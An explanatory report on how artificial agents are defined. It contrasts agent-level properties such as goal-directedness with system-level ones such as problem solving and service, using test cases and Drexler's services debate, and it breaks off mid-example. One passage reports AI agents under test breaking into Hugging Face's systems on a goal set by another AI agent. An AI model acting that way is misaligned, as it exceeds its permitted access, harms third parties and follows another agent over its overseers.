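# Agent-level and system-level properties in the definition of artificial agents

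## What is being defined, and the two kinds of property

In computer science, an agent is roughly a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers apply the word to robots, trading programs, language models that can operate a web browser, and much simpler devices. An artificial agent is an agent that somebody built. Researchers have long disagreed about what makes a system an agent. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Bent quotes a statement from a 1999 textbook that no universally accepted definition existed, and proposes a graded notion called "agenticness".

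Computer scientists have often called a system an agent because it solves people's problems or provides them with a service. Critics answer that a definition should look at how the system selects its behaviour, above all whether it pursues goals and chooses sensibly among its available actions.

Two examples are a spreadsheet solver and a thermostat. Solver is an add-in for Microsoft Excel. The user picks one cell to maximise, minimise or set to a chosen value, names up to 200 cells that Solver may change, and adds any constraints. In a worked example in Microsoft's *Define and solve a problem by using Solver*, Solver divides an advertising budget of at most $20,000 between two quarters to maximise total profit. A thermostat compares one temperature reading with one setting and switches the heating on or off.

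Solver does harder work than a thermostat, but Microsoft calls it an "add-in program", while thermostats appear on lists of agents. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* lists them with worms, dogs, robots, companies and countries, and Roli's lecture slides, *Intelligent agents*, list them with humans and robots. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) noticed that their definition included the thermostat, and accepted the result. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt when the relation between its actions and their results changes. None of these writers bases the decision on how hard the thermostat's problem is. If solving problems made something an agent, Solver would have the better claim, so people who call the thermostat an agent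 and Solver a program must be using a different criterion.

### Two senses of the word

Some of the confusion arises because "agent" has two senses in ordinary English. It can mean someone who acts, from the Latin *agere*, to do, as Russell and Norvig remark in a passage that Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). It can also mean someone who acts on another's behalf, like an estate agent or an attorney.

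Lawyers have defined precisely what it means to act for another. In the definition in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent must then act only for the principal's benefit. Software does not fit this definition neatly, because a program does not consent to anything. Economists have their own version, the principal–agent model, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), treat it and the law of agency as useful for understanding AI agents. Molina notes in *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) that some writers in AI also describe an agent as a system that performs tasks on behalf of its user.

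Franklin and Graesser pointed out that one sense of "agent" depends on the other. Acting for someone presupposes acting, but a worm acts without representing anyone. They therefore defined an agent in the sense of one who acts, as a system that senses and acts on its environment over time in pursuit of its own agenda.

Many definitions of software agents combine the sense of acting with the sense of acting for another. An IBM white paper that Franklin and Graesser quote described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program, with some degree of independence. The independence reflects the first sense, and the user reflects the second. A reader who takes "agent" to mean "representative" will naturally ask what the user gets from it, which may be one reason definitions of agents often mention services.

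### The loop of observation and action

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave the broad definition that later writers keep returning to. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their widely used textbook, they call an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. Sensors and actuators need not be physical. A program can take in keystrokes, files and network packets, and act by writing to a screen, a disk or a network.

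Russell and Norvig's definition is broad. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. This objection probably would not have troubled Russell and Norvig much, since they offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

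The picture behind the definition is a loop, and a little notation makes it exact. Call anything with inputs and outputs that an onlooker can tell apart from its surroundings a *system*, and call whatever supplies its inputs and is affected by its outputs its *environment*. At step *t* the system receives an observation oₜ and produces an action aₜ. Everything that has passed between the two sides up to that observation is the history:

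hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The system's *policy*, π, is the rule that determines its next action from what it has received so far. The rule may involve chance, so π(a | hₜ) is the probability of action a after history hₜ. The environment has a rule of the same form, in which e(o | hₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the next observation is o, given the history and the action just taken. The new observation is added to the history, and the loop repeats.

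For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, oₜ is the current reading and there are two actions, on and off. The policy is π(on | hₜ) = 1 when oₜ is below 20, and 0 otherwise. Earlier readings don't affect the action. The environment includes the room, the boiler and the weather, and turning the heating on makes a higher reading more likely a few steps later.

*Intelligent Agents* has a version without chance, in which an "agent function" assigns one action to every possible sequence of inputs. Its standard example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, each clean or dirty. The cleaner senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible inputs. A table of the function for every input sequence up to ten steps long has about 1.4 million rows, but a one-line program can produce the same actions: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other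 square. Russell and Norvig stress the difference between the function (which action follows which inputs) and the program (the mechanism that produces the action). Two cleaners could have the same function but quite different programs, so a phrase like "how a system selects its behaviour" can refer to either one.

The loop alone does not distinguish agents from environments. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use almost the same notation and point out that it is symmetric: exchanging the set of actions for the set of observations swaps the roles of agent and environment. The room therefore fits the notation as well as the thermostat does, since it receives "on" or "off" and returns a temperature. Anything with inputs and outputs has a policy in this sense, so a definition of agents needs some further property.

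### Agent-level and system-level properties

The proposals for that further property fall into two groups. A system has a *system-level property* because of what it gives to something outside itself. Having solved a problem is an example, if somebody else posed the problem and the system returns an answer. Providing a service is another, because a service takes at least two parties. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, defines a user as whoever, human or AI, makes the initial request for an agent's services.

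An *agent-level property* concerns how a system selects its own behaviour. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Rationality is choosing the action expected to do best by a given standard, based on what the system has perceived and knows.

Either kind of property can change without the other. If a family moves out and leaves the heating on, the thermostat no longer serves anyone but switches the boiler exactly as before. A system-level property has been lost, while every agent-level property remains. If the family instead stays and replaces the thermostat with a timer that runs the boiler for twenty minutes in every hour, the rooms may be just as warm and the service just as good in steady weather. But the device now selects its behaviour differently, because the timer does not respond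 to temperature.

"Agent-level" and "system-level" have no settled definition in the literature, and "system-level" often means "of the whole rather than of a part". In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) recommend turning from individual agents to "system-level properties", such as self-organisation and intelligence that emerges across a distributed network. Miehling and colleagues use "system level" for a collection of agents, people and surroundings, and argue that the collection can have a kind of agency its members lack. Researchers on multi-agent systems draw a similar contrast between "micro" and "macro". In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), the micro level is the individual agent and the macro level is the protocols and institutions through which agents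 interact.

That contrast is about size and is independent of the one drawn here. A swarm of small robots might together push a crate towards a door and correct course when somebody moves the door. Miehling and colleagues could say that the swarm has agency at the system level. In this report's terms, the swarm is the system under discussion, and its goal-directedness is an agent-level property because it concerns how the swarm selects what it does. The fact that the crate's owner wanted it moved is a system-level fact about the same swarm.

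Published definitions differ in how much they rely on each kind of property. Biehl's working definition in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses only agent-level properties. It defines an agent as a distinguished entity, within a larger system, that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. Foster takes a similar view in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), writing that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The definition in the IBM white paper includes a system-level property, since it refers to operations carried out for a user.

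The best-known list comes from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 gave four properties as the most general way in which people used the term:

- Autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, possibly including humans, through some kind of communication language.
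- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it does not merely respond, but takes the initiative and shows goal-directed behaviour.

Wooldridge and Jennings called this a weak notion of agency, to separate it from stronger ones that credit agents with beliefs and intentions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* still relies on it. Three of the four properties are plainly agent-level. Social ability is harder to place, since it takes a second party, but the list does not require that party to gain anything, so a program that negotiated with its neighbours to no one's benefit would qualify.

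### Five test cases

Any criterion for agency has to give some verdict on particular systems, and five of them recur throughout the discussion.

The thermostat has one sensor and one switch, and a person chooses its setting. As long as it has power, it turns the heating on when the temperature is below that setting and off otherwise.

The payroll program is an example from Franklin and Graesser, who tested it against several definitions. It reads employees' hours and rates of pay, calculates what each is owed, writes out the payments and stops until someone runs it again. Franklin and Graesser also considered a variant that starts itself on a certain day of the month.

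MYCIN is an expert system that a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the program asks the physician typed questions, applies about 500 if–then rules to the answers, and prints a diagnosis and a recommended drug with its dose. Its developers call its reasoning "goal-directed" in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, meaning that it works backwards from a question to the data needed to answer it. This is a narrower idea than goal-directedness as defined above.

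The Go-playing network is a neural network that takes a board position as input and returns a probability for each possible move. A small program around it plays one of the more probable moves, the opponent replies, and the program feeds the new position back into the network. Its designers trained the network over many games, adjusting it to favour moves that led to wins.

The coding agent is a language model inside a *scaffold*, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. Without the scaffold, the model is what Foster calls a "stateless inference engine", which turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. When a user asks the agent to "make the failing test pass", the model writes text, the scaffold carries out any commands in that text (opening a file, changing a line, running the tests), and the results go into the model's next prompt. This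 cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on turns. The agent's actions in the loop are mostly text, as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes of language-model agents generally.

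## Problem solving as a criterion

The classical account of a problem in artificial intelligence comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Burns and Vollmeyer (2000) summarise their 1972 version in *Problem Solving*. A problem has an initial state, a set of operators that turn one state into another, and a test for whether a state is a solution. The initial state and the operators determine which states are reachable. Solving the problem means searching those states until one passes the test.

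The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, cut down to two disks, is small enough to work through. There are three pegs, A, B and C. A small disk sits on top of a large one on peg A, and the aim is to get both onto peg C. Write each state as a pair, with the small disk's peg first and the large disk's second:

- Initial state: (A, A).
- Operators: move the top disk on any peg to another peg, as long as it does not land on a smaller disk.
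- Test: is the state (C, C)?

There are nine possible states. From (A, A) only the small disk can move, either to B or to C. Moving it to C blocks the peg that the large disk needs, even though it looks like progress. Moving it to B gives (B, A). The large disk can then go to C, giving (B, C), and the small disk can follow, giving (C, C), which passes the test.

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, an early AI program, also needed a set of differences between states and a table linking each difference to operators that might remove it (Simon, 1973, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*). In the puzzle, the table would link "the large disk is not on C" to moving the large disk. The small disk is in the way, so it has to move first.

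This definition of a problem doesn't specify who or what solves it. A child, a program or a lucky series of random moves could get from (A, A) to (C, C). The definition doesn't require an outside world either. Simon remarks that the General Problem Solver worked on the problem as formally presented to it, not on anything external. *Lifeworld Analysis* makes a related criticism of Newell and Simon's theory, arguing that it tends to blur the difference between an agent and its environment. That makes the theory an awkward starting point for defining agents.

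### Jennings's definition

Nicholas Jennings nevertheless gave problem solving a prominent place. Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, starts from a one-sentence characterisation: an agent is an encapsulated computer system, situated in some environment, that can act there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. He then spells this out in five conditions:

- Agents are "clearly identifiable problem solving entities" with well-defined boundaries and interfaces.
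- They are situated in a particular environment, which they sense and act on.
- They have a specific purpose, in the form of objectives to achieve.
- They are autonomous, in much the same sense as in the list that Jennings and Wooldridge published in 1995.
- They show flexible problem-solving behaviour in pursuit of their objectives, which combines the reactivity and pro-activeness of the 1995 list.

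Jennings presents these conditions as necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient, so he would reject the claim that solving problems alone makes a system an agent. Only that claim would make problem solving a criterion in its own right, so it is worth testing before the weaker one.

### Problem solvers that are not agents

MYCIN was a very good problem solver. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan et al., 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. They judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings, the best physician's in 62.5%, and the student's in 30%. With only ten cases,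 MYCIN's lead over the best physician was two ratings out of 80, so the safe conclusion is that it did about as well as that physician.

MYCIN's diagnosis also loosely fits the classical account. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that it can be seen as a form of search through a fixed list of 120 organisms, in which the program looks for evidence for or against the candidates.

The program did all this through a keyboard. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session in which the program asks a user 43 numbered questions about a 34-year-old man with meningitis, then recommends ampicillin and gentamicin in doses based on his weight. The patient was real, but nobody used MYCIN to treat him. The developers had planned to test the program on hospital wards but never did.

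In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) require an agent to be situated in an environment, and they use MYCIN as an example of a system that fails this requirement. MYCIN had no sensors and got its information through "a user acting as a middle man". It gave advice to a third party instead of acting on any environment itself.

One could argue that MYCIN was an agent because asking a question is an action and the physician at the keyboard was its environment. The coding agent also acts mostly by producing text. But this argument relies on MYCIN's questions, not its diagnoses, so it would apply equally well to a version of MYCIN that prescribed the wrong drugs. How much contact with an environment an agent needs is a separate matter.

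Few people would call a pocket calculator or a logic solver an agent, yet both solve problems. The calculator starts from "12 × 12", applies the rules of arithmetic and stops when it has a single number. The logic solver looks for a way to make a formula such as "(p or q) and not p" true. The initial state is the formula with neither letter settled, the operators set a letter to true or false, and the test is whether the whole formula comes out true. Setting p to false and q to true passes the test. Simon discusses a similar case, the search for proofs in formal logic, where a mechanical proof checker can serve as the test and there is no external "real world" to be concerned about.

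Requiring harder problems does not help either. Identifying the structures of proteins was a famously hard problem, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a program for doing it. Yet Chai and Railton observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026) that people do not typically consider AlphaFold an agent, because it does nothing except predict. Buchanan notes in *Research on Expert Systems* that all AI programs show some expertise at problem solving, to the extent that they reason well about a problem area. If that expertise were enough for agency, every competent AI program would be an agent, and calling one an agent would add nothing.

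### Agents that solve nothing

The weaker claim is that solving problems is necessary for being an agent. Suppose a user asks the coding agent to make a failing test pass, but a typo in the test requires a function to return both 3 and 4 for the same input. The agent keeps editing the function and rerunning the test until it runs out of turns, though no change to the function can make the test pass. The agent solves nothing, yet it chooses its actions in the same way as on a task it completes. It would be odd to say that it stopped being an agent because the test was faulty.

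Published definitions mostly do not require an agent to succeed at solving problems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects several of them. Russell and Norvig's requires only perceiving and acting. Castelfranchi's, from 1995, requires behaviour that is "goal-oriented" toward a certain state of the world, but a system can be oriented toward a state that it never reaches. *What is an intelligent system?* treats how well an agent performs a task as one measure of its intelligence, so by that measure a system that always fails is unintelligent but still an agent.

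Some agents do no problem solving in the classical sense, even when they succeed. Jennings and his co-authors describe the "subsumption architecture", which the roboticist Rodney Brooks developed in the 1980s. An agent of this kind is a collection of simple behaviours, each of which turns sensory input directly into a suggested action. One behaviour can suppress another, so avoiding an obstacle might override wandering. These behaviours involve no search, yet Jennings and his co-authors call the result an agent.

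A defender could reply that "problem solving" means working on problems, whether or not one succeeds, and that a robot steering round a chair is working on one. Burns and Vollmeyer report that psychologists' definitions of the phrase range from little more than solving the Tower of Hanoi to "every goal oriented activity". On the wide reading, both the failing coding agent and Brooks's robots meet the criterion. But problem solving then means the same as goal-directedness, so the criterion has changed from a system-level property to an agent-level one.

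### Problem solving as one part of a package

A better defence is that nobody serious proposed problem solving as the only criterion. Jennings sets four other conditions. Barbara Hayes-Roth's definition, which *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) quotes, also requires intelligent agents to perceive, act and reason, and solving problems is only one use of that reasoning. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge say explicitly that having all the attributes together distinguishes agents from expert systems and other software.

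This is a fair reply, and it answers the objections to Jennings based on MYCIN and the calculator. But removing the words "problem solving" from the definition would not make agents of MYCIN, the thermostat or ordinary software objects (the bundles of data and procedures from which many programs are built), because another condition excludes each of them. MYCIN isn't situated. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge accept that the thermostat is situated and autonomous, but exclude it because it cannot act flexibly. Software objects are not autonomous since, as Jennings explains, any object can trigger the public procedures of any other, which has no control over whether they run.

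The problem-solving condition excludes something by itself only if some system senses and acts, controls its own behaviour and flexibly pursues its objectives, but solves no problems. On the narrow reading, Brooks's robots might be such systems, but excluding them looks like a mistake. On the wide reading, it is hard to think of such a system, because flexibly pursuing an objective is already problem solving. The 1998 paper seems to support this, since its definition of an agent has three key concepts (situatedness, autonomy and flexibility) and no separate condition about solving problems.

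Jennings probably included the phrase because he was writing about how to build large programs. The usual way to tackle a large problem is to divide it into smaller ones, and he recommends giving each of these to a component that runs continuously and decides for itself what to do and when. An engineer who rebuilt the payroll program this way might have one component chase missing timesheets, another work out tax and a third deal with the bank. "Problem solving entity" is a good name for such a component because the engineer divides the program according to the problems to be solved. The name describes the job the engineer gives the component, but its autonomy and flexibility make it an agent.

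### What a finished solution reveals

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and the AI proved that it can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI later published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run that check, so people don't have to trust OpenAI that the mathematics is correct.

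This is close to an ideal case of problem solving in Newell and Simon's sense, with Lean as the mechanical test that Simon had in mind in 1973. But the test applies only to the finished proof. Lean would have accepted the same file if a mathematician had typed it by hand or a single model had produced it in reply to one prompt. The information that agents were involved comes from OpenAI. According to The Next Web, the company told reporters that about 10,000 of them had worked for 88 hours. Its public announcement, which Smithsonian Magazine reproduced, credited "a group of agents".

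Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the questions that followed about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Checking the proof again won't answer those questions, because they concern the history of the work. Similarly, the specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions could judge whether a treatment was acceptable without knowing that a program had chosen it.

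### Problem solving as evidence of agency

Problem solving may still be relevant to agency. Chai and Railton argue that being an agent makes a system better at solving problems. An agent acts with some expectation of what will happen, and when the result is different, it can correct its picture of the world. A system that never acts has no such results to learn from. They also argue from evolution that even the earliest organisms had to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce, and that agency equipped them to do it.

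Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its play improved as its developers removed human input. This supports the claim about learning, but it is weaker evidence about the resulting system, because a network trained to play Go keeps its skill after it stops learning.

If Chai and Railton are right, a solved problem is evidence of agency, and a standard formula from probability theory shows how strong the evidence is:

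odds of agency after seeing the solution = odds before × P(solution | agent) ÷ P(solution | not an agent)

In a hypothetical example, an unknown system with a 50% chance of being an agent repairs a fault in a large, unfamiliar program. If 60% of agents but only 10% of other systems could do that, the probability that the system is an agent rises to about 86%. If it instead multiplies two long numbers, the probability stays at 50%, because calculators do that as reliably as anything else. The evidence is strongest for tasks that are hard to finish without trying things and reacting to the results, which are not necessarily the tasks people find hardest.

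If problem solving is treated as evidence of agency rather than as its definition, better evidence can also override it. Someone who knew only that AlphaFold had worked out the structures of proteins might reasonably guess that it was an agent. They could drop that guess after learning that it only takes in a description of a protein and returns a predicted structure. If solving problems were what made something an agent, they would have to keep calling AlphaFold one.

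## Service provision as a criterion

Definitions of agents that mention service usually list it as one condition among several. Jacques Ferber, a French researcher on multi-agent systems, listed it seventh of nine in a 1995 definition, which Tolba (2017) quotes in full in *Une Nouvelle Approche de Planification Distribuée Dynamique*. Ferber defines an agent as a physical or virtual entity that can act in an environment, perceive part of it and communicate with other agents. It has its own resources and at most a partial picture of its surroundings, and it may be able to reproduce. It has objectives, or a measure of satisfaction or survival that it tries to optimise, and its behaviour tends towards meeting them. It also has skills and offers services.

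Services look like a late addition. Tolba also quotes Ferber's 1991 definition, which includes objectives, resources and skills but not services. Services play little part even in the 1995 list, whose final condition bases an agent's behaviour on its objectives, resources, skills, perceptions, representations and the messages it receives. Because that condition omits services, an entity that stopped offering any could go on behaving as before.

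IBM gave a bigger role to the party an agent serves. Its 1996 technical paper, *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, has almost the same definition as the white paper that Franklin and Graesser quoted, and gives the example of an agent attached to a program for reading internet news. Every half-hour the agent starts up, fetches new articles and applies the user's rules to them. When it finds an article about Java security, it files it in a newsgroup customised for that user. IBM also envisaged "surrogates" that would keep working on the network while a travelling user was offline. It rated agents on scales of intelligence, mobility and agency, and defined agency as the degree of autonomy and authority an agent has. An agent's autonomy depends on how the software runs, but somebody else has to grant its authority.

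In *Software agents* (1996), Hyacinth Nwana, then at British Telecom's laboratories, saw no chance of consensus on what an agent is and offered a definition only for "when we really have to": a component of software or hardware that can act to accomplish tasks on behalf of its user. Nwana complained that under such a definition "any old software is conceivably recastable as agent-based software", and preferred to list types of agent, using three attributes (autonomy, learning and cooperation) and counting only systems that combine at least two of them. Service to a user is therefore not enough to make a system an agent in this typology. Most expert systems accomplish tasks for their users and work largely on their own, but they are excluded because they typically neither cooperate nor learn.

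Engineers had a practical reason to talk about services. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) wrote standards so that agents from different makers could work together. Its specification for managing agents (FIPA, 2000) describes an agent as the fundamental actor on a platform, combining "one or more service capabilities" into a single running whole. Agents can advertise their services in a yellow-pages directory and look up those of others. FIPA left the internal design of agents to their developers, so its standard could describe the services agents offered but could hardly define agents by how they choose their actions.

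An agent can meet the FIPA standard without serving anyone. It must have an owner and register with the platform's management system, but it doesn't have to advertise in the directory, and FIPA explicitly allows it to refuse a request for a service it has advertised. *An example*, a slide from a 2003 talk by the web standards body W3C, is even less strict. It describes an agent as having a legal owner and acting on behalf of another person, entity or process, but says only that it "may" provide services.

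*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an AI agent as a software system, including one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions within it. Services are no longer part of the definition of an agent and appear only in the definition of a user. Suppose a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks the chatbot something back, it does not become the chatbot's user, because it didn't make the original request.

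Iason Gabriel and colleagues used service to distinguish AI assistants from other artificial agents, not to define agents in general. Their 2024 definition describes an assistant as an artificial agent whose function is to plan and carry out actions "on behalf of a user". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* includes this definition in its collection, where it could seem to make service a criterion for all agents.

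### Removing the beneficiary

The main objection to the criterion goes as follows:

1. A service is a relation between a system and somebody who benefits from it.
2. The beneficiary can disappear while the system stays exactly as it was.
3. The service then ends, but the system still selects its actions in the same way.
4. A system that was an agent remains one as long as it selects its actions in the same way.
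5. So the service was not what made it an agent.

The thermostat left running in an empty house fits this pattern, and so does IBM's news-reading agent. Suppose the agent's user changes jobs and nobody closes the account. The agent still fetches new articles every half-hour and files the ones about Java security in a newsgroup that nobody will open again. It is no longer useful, but an engineer could not tell when it stopped being useful by examining its rules, its timer and the record of what it had done.

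The case is less clear when the beneficiary also supplies the inputs. A coding agent whose user has left gets no more requests and sits idle. Its behaviour changes, but its policy stays the same, because only the histories that occur are different. One could check this with a script that sends the agent the kind of requests the user used to send. The agent would work on them as usual, even though nobody would read the results.

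The argument depends mostly on the assumption that an agent stays an agent as long as it selects its actions in the same way. Some statuses can change without any change in whoever holds them. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if he is on the other side of the world. If agency were like marriage, a system could stop being an agent even though nothing about it had changed. The first three steps don't rule this out, so a critic has to argue separately that agency depends on how a system works. That argument is plausible only for "agent" in the sense of one who acts.

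The philosopher John Searle reached the early steps of the argument by a different route in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He distinguished the features an object has independently of observers and users from those it has only relative to them. A screwdriver has a certain mass and chemical composition regardless of what people think, but it is a screwdriver because people made it to drive screws or use it for that. Searle held that all functions are features of the second kind, even those of bodily organs. The heart causes blood to circulate, which is a plain fact about the body, but calling this its function brings in a standard, such as the value we place on survival.

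A service is a function in Searle's sense. The news-reading agent moves text from one file to another, and this counts as keeping someone informed because a person wanted to be informed. On Searle's view, the service can therefore end while the program keeps running.

Ruth Millikan is among the philosophers who disagree about functions, arguing that a thing's function comes from its history. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helps explain why there are hearts today. On this view, a tin opener at the bottom of a lake is still for opening tins, and the abandoned news agent is still for informing its user. This may well be the better account of functions, but it does little to support the service criterion, because a system can be *for* serving someone without serving anyone, just as the tin opener in the lake isn't opening any tins. Searle's view is awkward for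 the critics too, since people also ascribe goals to the objects they use.

### Services from things that are not agents

A web server sends pages on request, and "service" is the ordinary technical word for what it provides. A vending machine takes a coin and drops a can. Few people would call either of them an agent. Somebody following Russell and Norvig could choose to view both as agents, but whether they serve customers would make no difference. The vending machine could equally be viewed as an agent if a technician were testing it with tokens in a locked warehouse.

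Many drinks machines also contain a thermostat to keep the cans cold. People who count thermostats as agents would presumably say that the cooling unit is an agent inside the machine. The coin slot and dispensing mechanism have a weaker claim to being agents, even though they are the parts that deal with the customer.

Franklin and Graesser compare two spell checkers that provide roughly the same service, correct spelling, but classify them differently. They say that an ordinary spell checker in a word processor is typically not an agent, because it stops after each time the writer runs it and its output does not normally affect what it senses later. A spell checker that watched the writer type and corrected mistakes as they were made "might well be an agent". They conclude that tasks do not define software agents, although some tasks may need an agent to carry them out.

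A defender could answer that acting on someone's behalf is more than being useful to them. That is true, and it may explain why the web server doesn't act on behalf of its visitors, who are more like customers than employers. But the vending machine sells drinks on behalf of the company that owns it, and the payroll program pays wages on behalf of an employer. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), which concerned an automatic ticket machine at a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the proprietor makes the offer to customers by holding the machine out as ready to take their money, so he had no need to treat the machine as anyone's agent.

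### Agents with nobody to serve

Suppose a gardening robot works in a walled garden. It waters plants when the soil is dry, finds another way round when a branch blocks the path, and returns to its charger before the battery runs out. Its owner dies, leaving no family, and nobody visits for some months, but the robot keeps watering. If it was an agent before the owner died, it is hard to see why it would have stopped being one afterwards.

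The robot would probably have a new owner under the law, even if only the state, so it might still meet a requirement like FIPA's that every agent have an owner. But an owner who has never heard of the robot doesn't benefit from it.

The best defence of the criterion is to weaken it so that it requires only the capability to provide a service, but almost everything has some capability of this kind. FIPA wrote of service *capabilities*, and the robot is still capable of looking after a garden for somebody. It keeps this capability when it loses its beneficiary, so the argument about removal doesn't work against the weaker criterion. However, a switched-off web server could also serve pages, and a river could carry boats. Nwana made the same complaint, that too much would count as an agent, about defining agents by the tasks they do for users.

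Franklin and Graesser would not need this repair. They say that no other entity has to supply any agent's input or "to interpret and use its output". Their classification of software agents includes computer viruses, which provide no service to the people whose machines they infect. A virus may once have served its author, but it can keep spreading long after the author has lost interest.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the behaviour as unintended, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that the goal of hacking the site was set by another AI agent "and not by any human". One could say that the agents were still in OpenAI's service, since people there had set the test. That description fits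 the test better than the break-in, which nobody had requested and OpenAI did not want. Yet people find the break-in the easiest part of the episode to describe as the work of agents.

### Drexler's services without a unified agent

The engineer Eric Drexler separated services from agents for a quite different purpose, which was to describe what very advanced AI might look like. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that its abilities could come from a large collection of AI services. Many writers had instead pictured a single system that was more capable than any human at almost everything and pursued its own goals in the world.

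A service in Drexler's sense performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns a translation and then stops. Developing new services can itself be a service. One system might propose designs for a new model, another might prepare the training data and a third might test the result. AI could then speed up the improvement of AI without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of services that could perform any task, including developing any service still missing.

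Drexler allowed for agents among these services. Some jobs call for a system that acts in the world and reacts to what happens, and he counted such a system as a service provider. He claimed that the collection as a whole would not amount to one agent maximising one utility function (a function that gives each outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes). For example, a city that wanted a new railway could get several designs from one set of services and cost estimates from another. People would then choose, and none of the services would need to have building the railway as a goal.

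Critics mostly doubted that AI would remain a collection of services. Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act, because waiting for human approval is slow and because a system that can choose its own experiments and data will learn faster. In 2019, commenting on Drexler's report, Richard Ngo doubted that a collection of services would keep up with a single general system. Another concern is that if one service plans for a company's long-term growth and directs the others accordingly, the collection may start to behave like an agent even though no component would count as one on its own.

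Developments since then favour the critics on at least one point, since customers evidently wanted systems that act. Levine observes that the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, write and run code and carry out complex projects. But a coding agent that takes a request, works within a limit on turns and returns the result is still fairly close to a service in Drexler's sense, so its success doesn't refute him.

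Drexler and his critics agreed that advanced AI would provide services of every kind, but disagreed about whether a unified agent would provide them. For the definition of an agent, the subject of this disagreement matters more than who was right. If providing a service made a system an agent, Drexler's proposal would have been a contradiction, and his critics could have dismissed it for that reason instead of arguing about competition and efficiency.

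### Acting for a principal

The argument so far has mostly relied on "agent" meaning one who acts. A defender of the service criterion can reject this meaning and appeal to law and economics, where an agent acts for a principal. In a widely cited 1976 paper on the theory of the firm, Michael Jensen and William Meckling included service in their definition of an agency relationship, which they described as a contract under which principals engage another person "to perform some service on their behalf".

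The argument from the missing beneficiary fails against the sense of "agent" used in law and economics, because an agent in that sense can lose the status without changing at all. When a client dies, for example, an estate agent's authority to act for that client generally ends, even if the agent carries on showing people round the house exactly as before. It is therefore wrong to say that service has nothing to do with being an agent in these fields.

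But Jensen and Meckling's definition continues: the arrangement involves delegating some decision-making authority to the agent. Economists care about that part because an agent may use the authority for ends of its own. A small example shows how much their model depends on it. A firm hires a salesperson, who makes a sale with probability 0.3 when coasting and 0.7 when working hard. Working hard costs the salesperson the equivalent of £40 in effort. On a flat wage, a salesperson who cares only about pay and effort will coast, since the pay is the same either way. If the firm adds a bonus *b* for a sale, hard work is worthwhile when the expected gain covers the cost:

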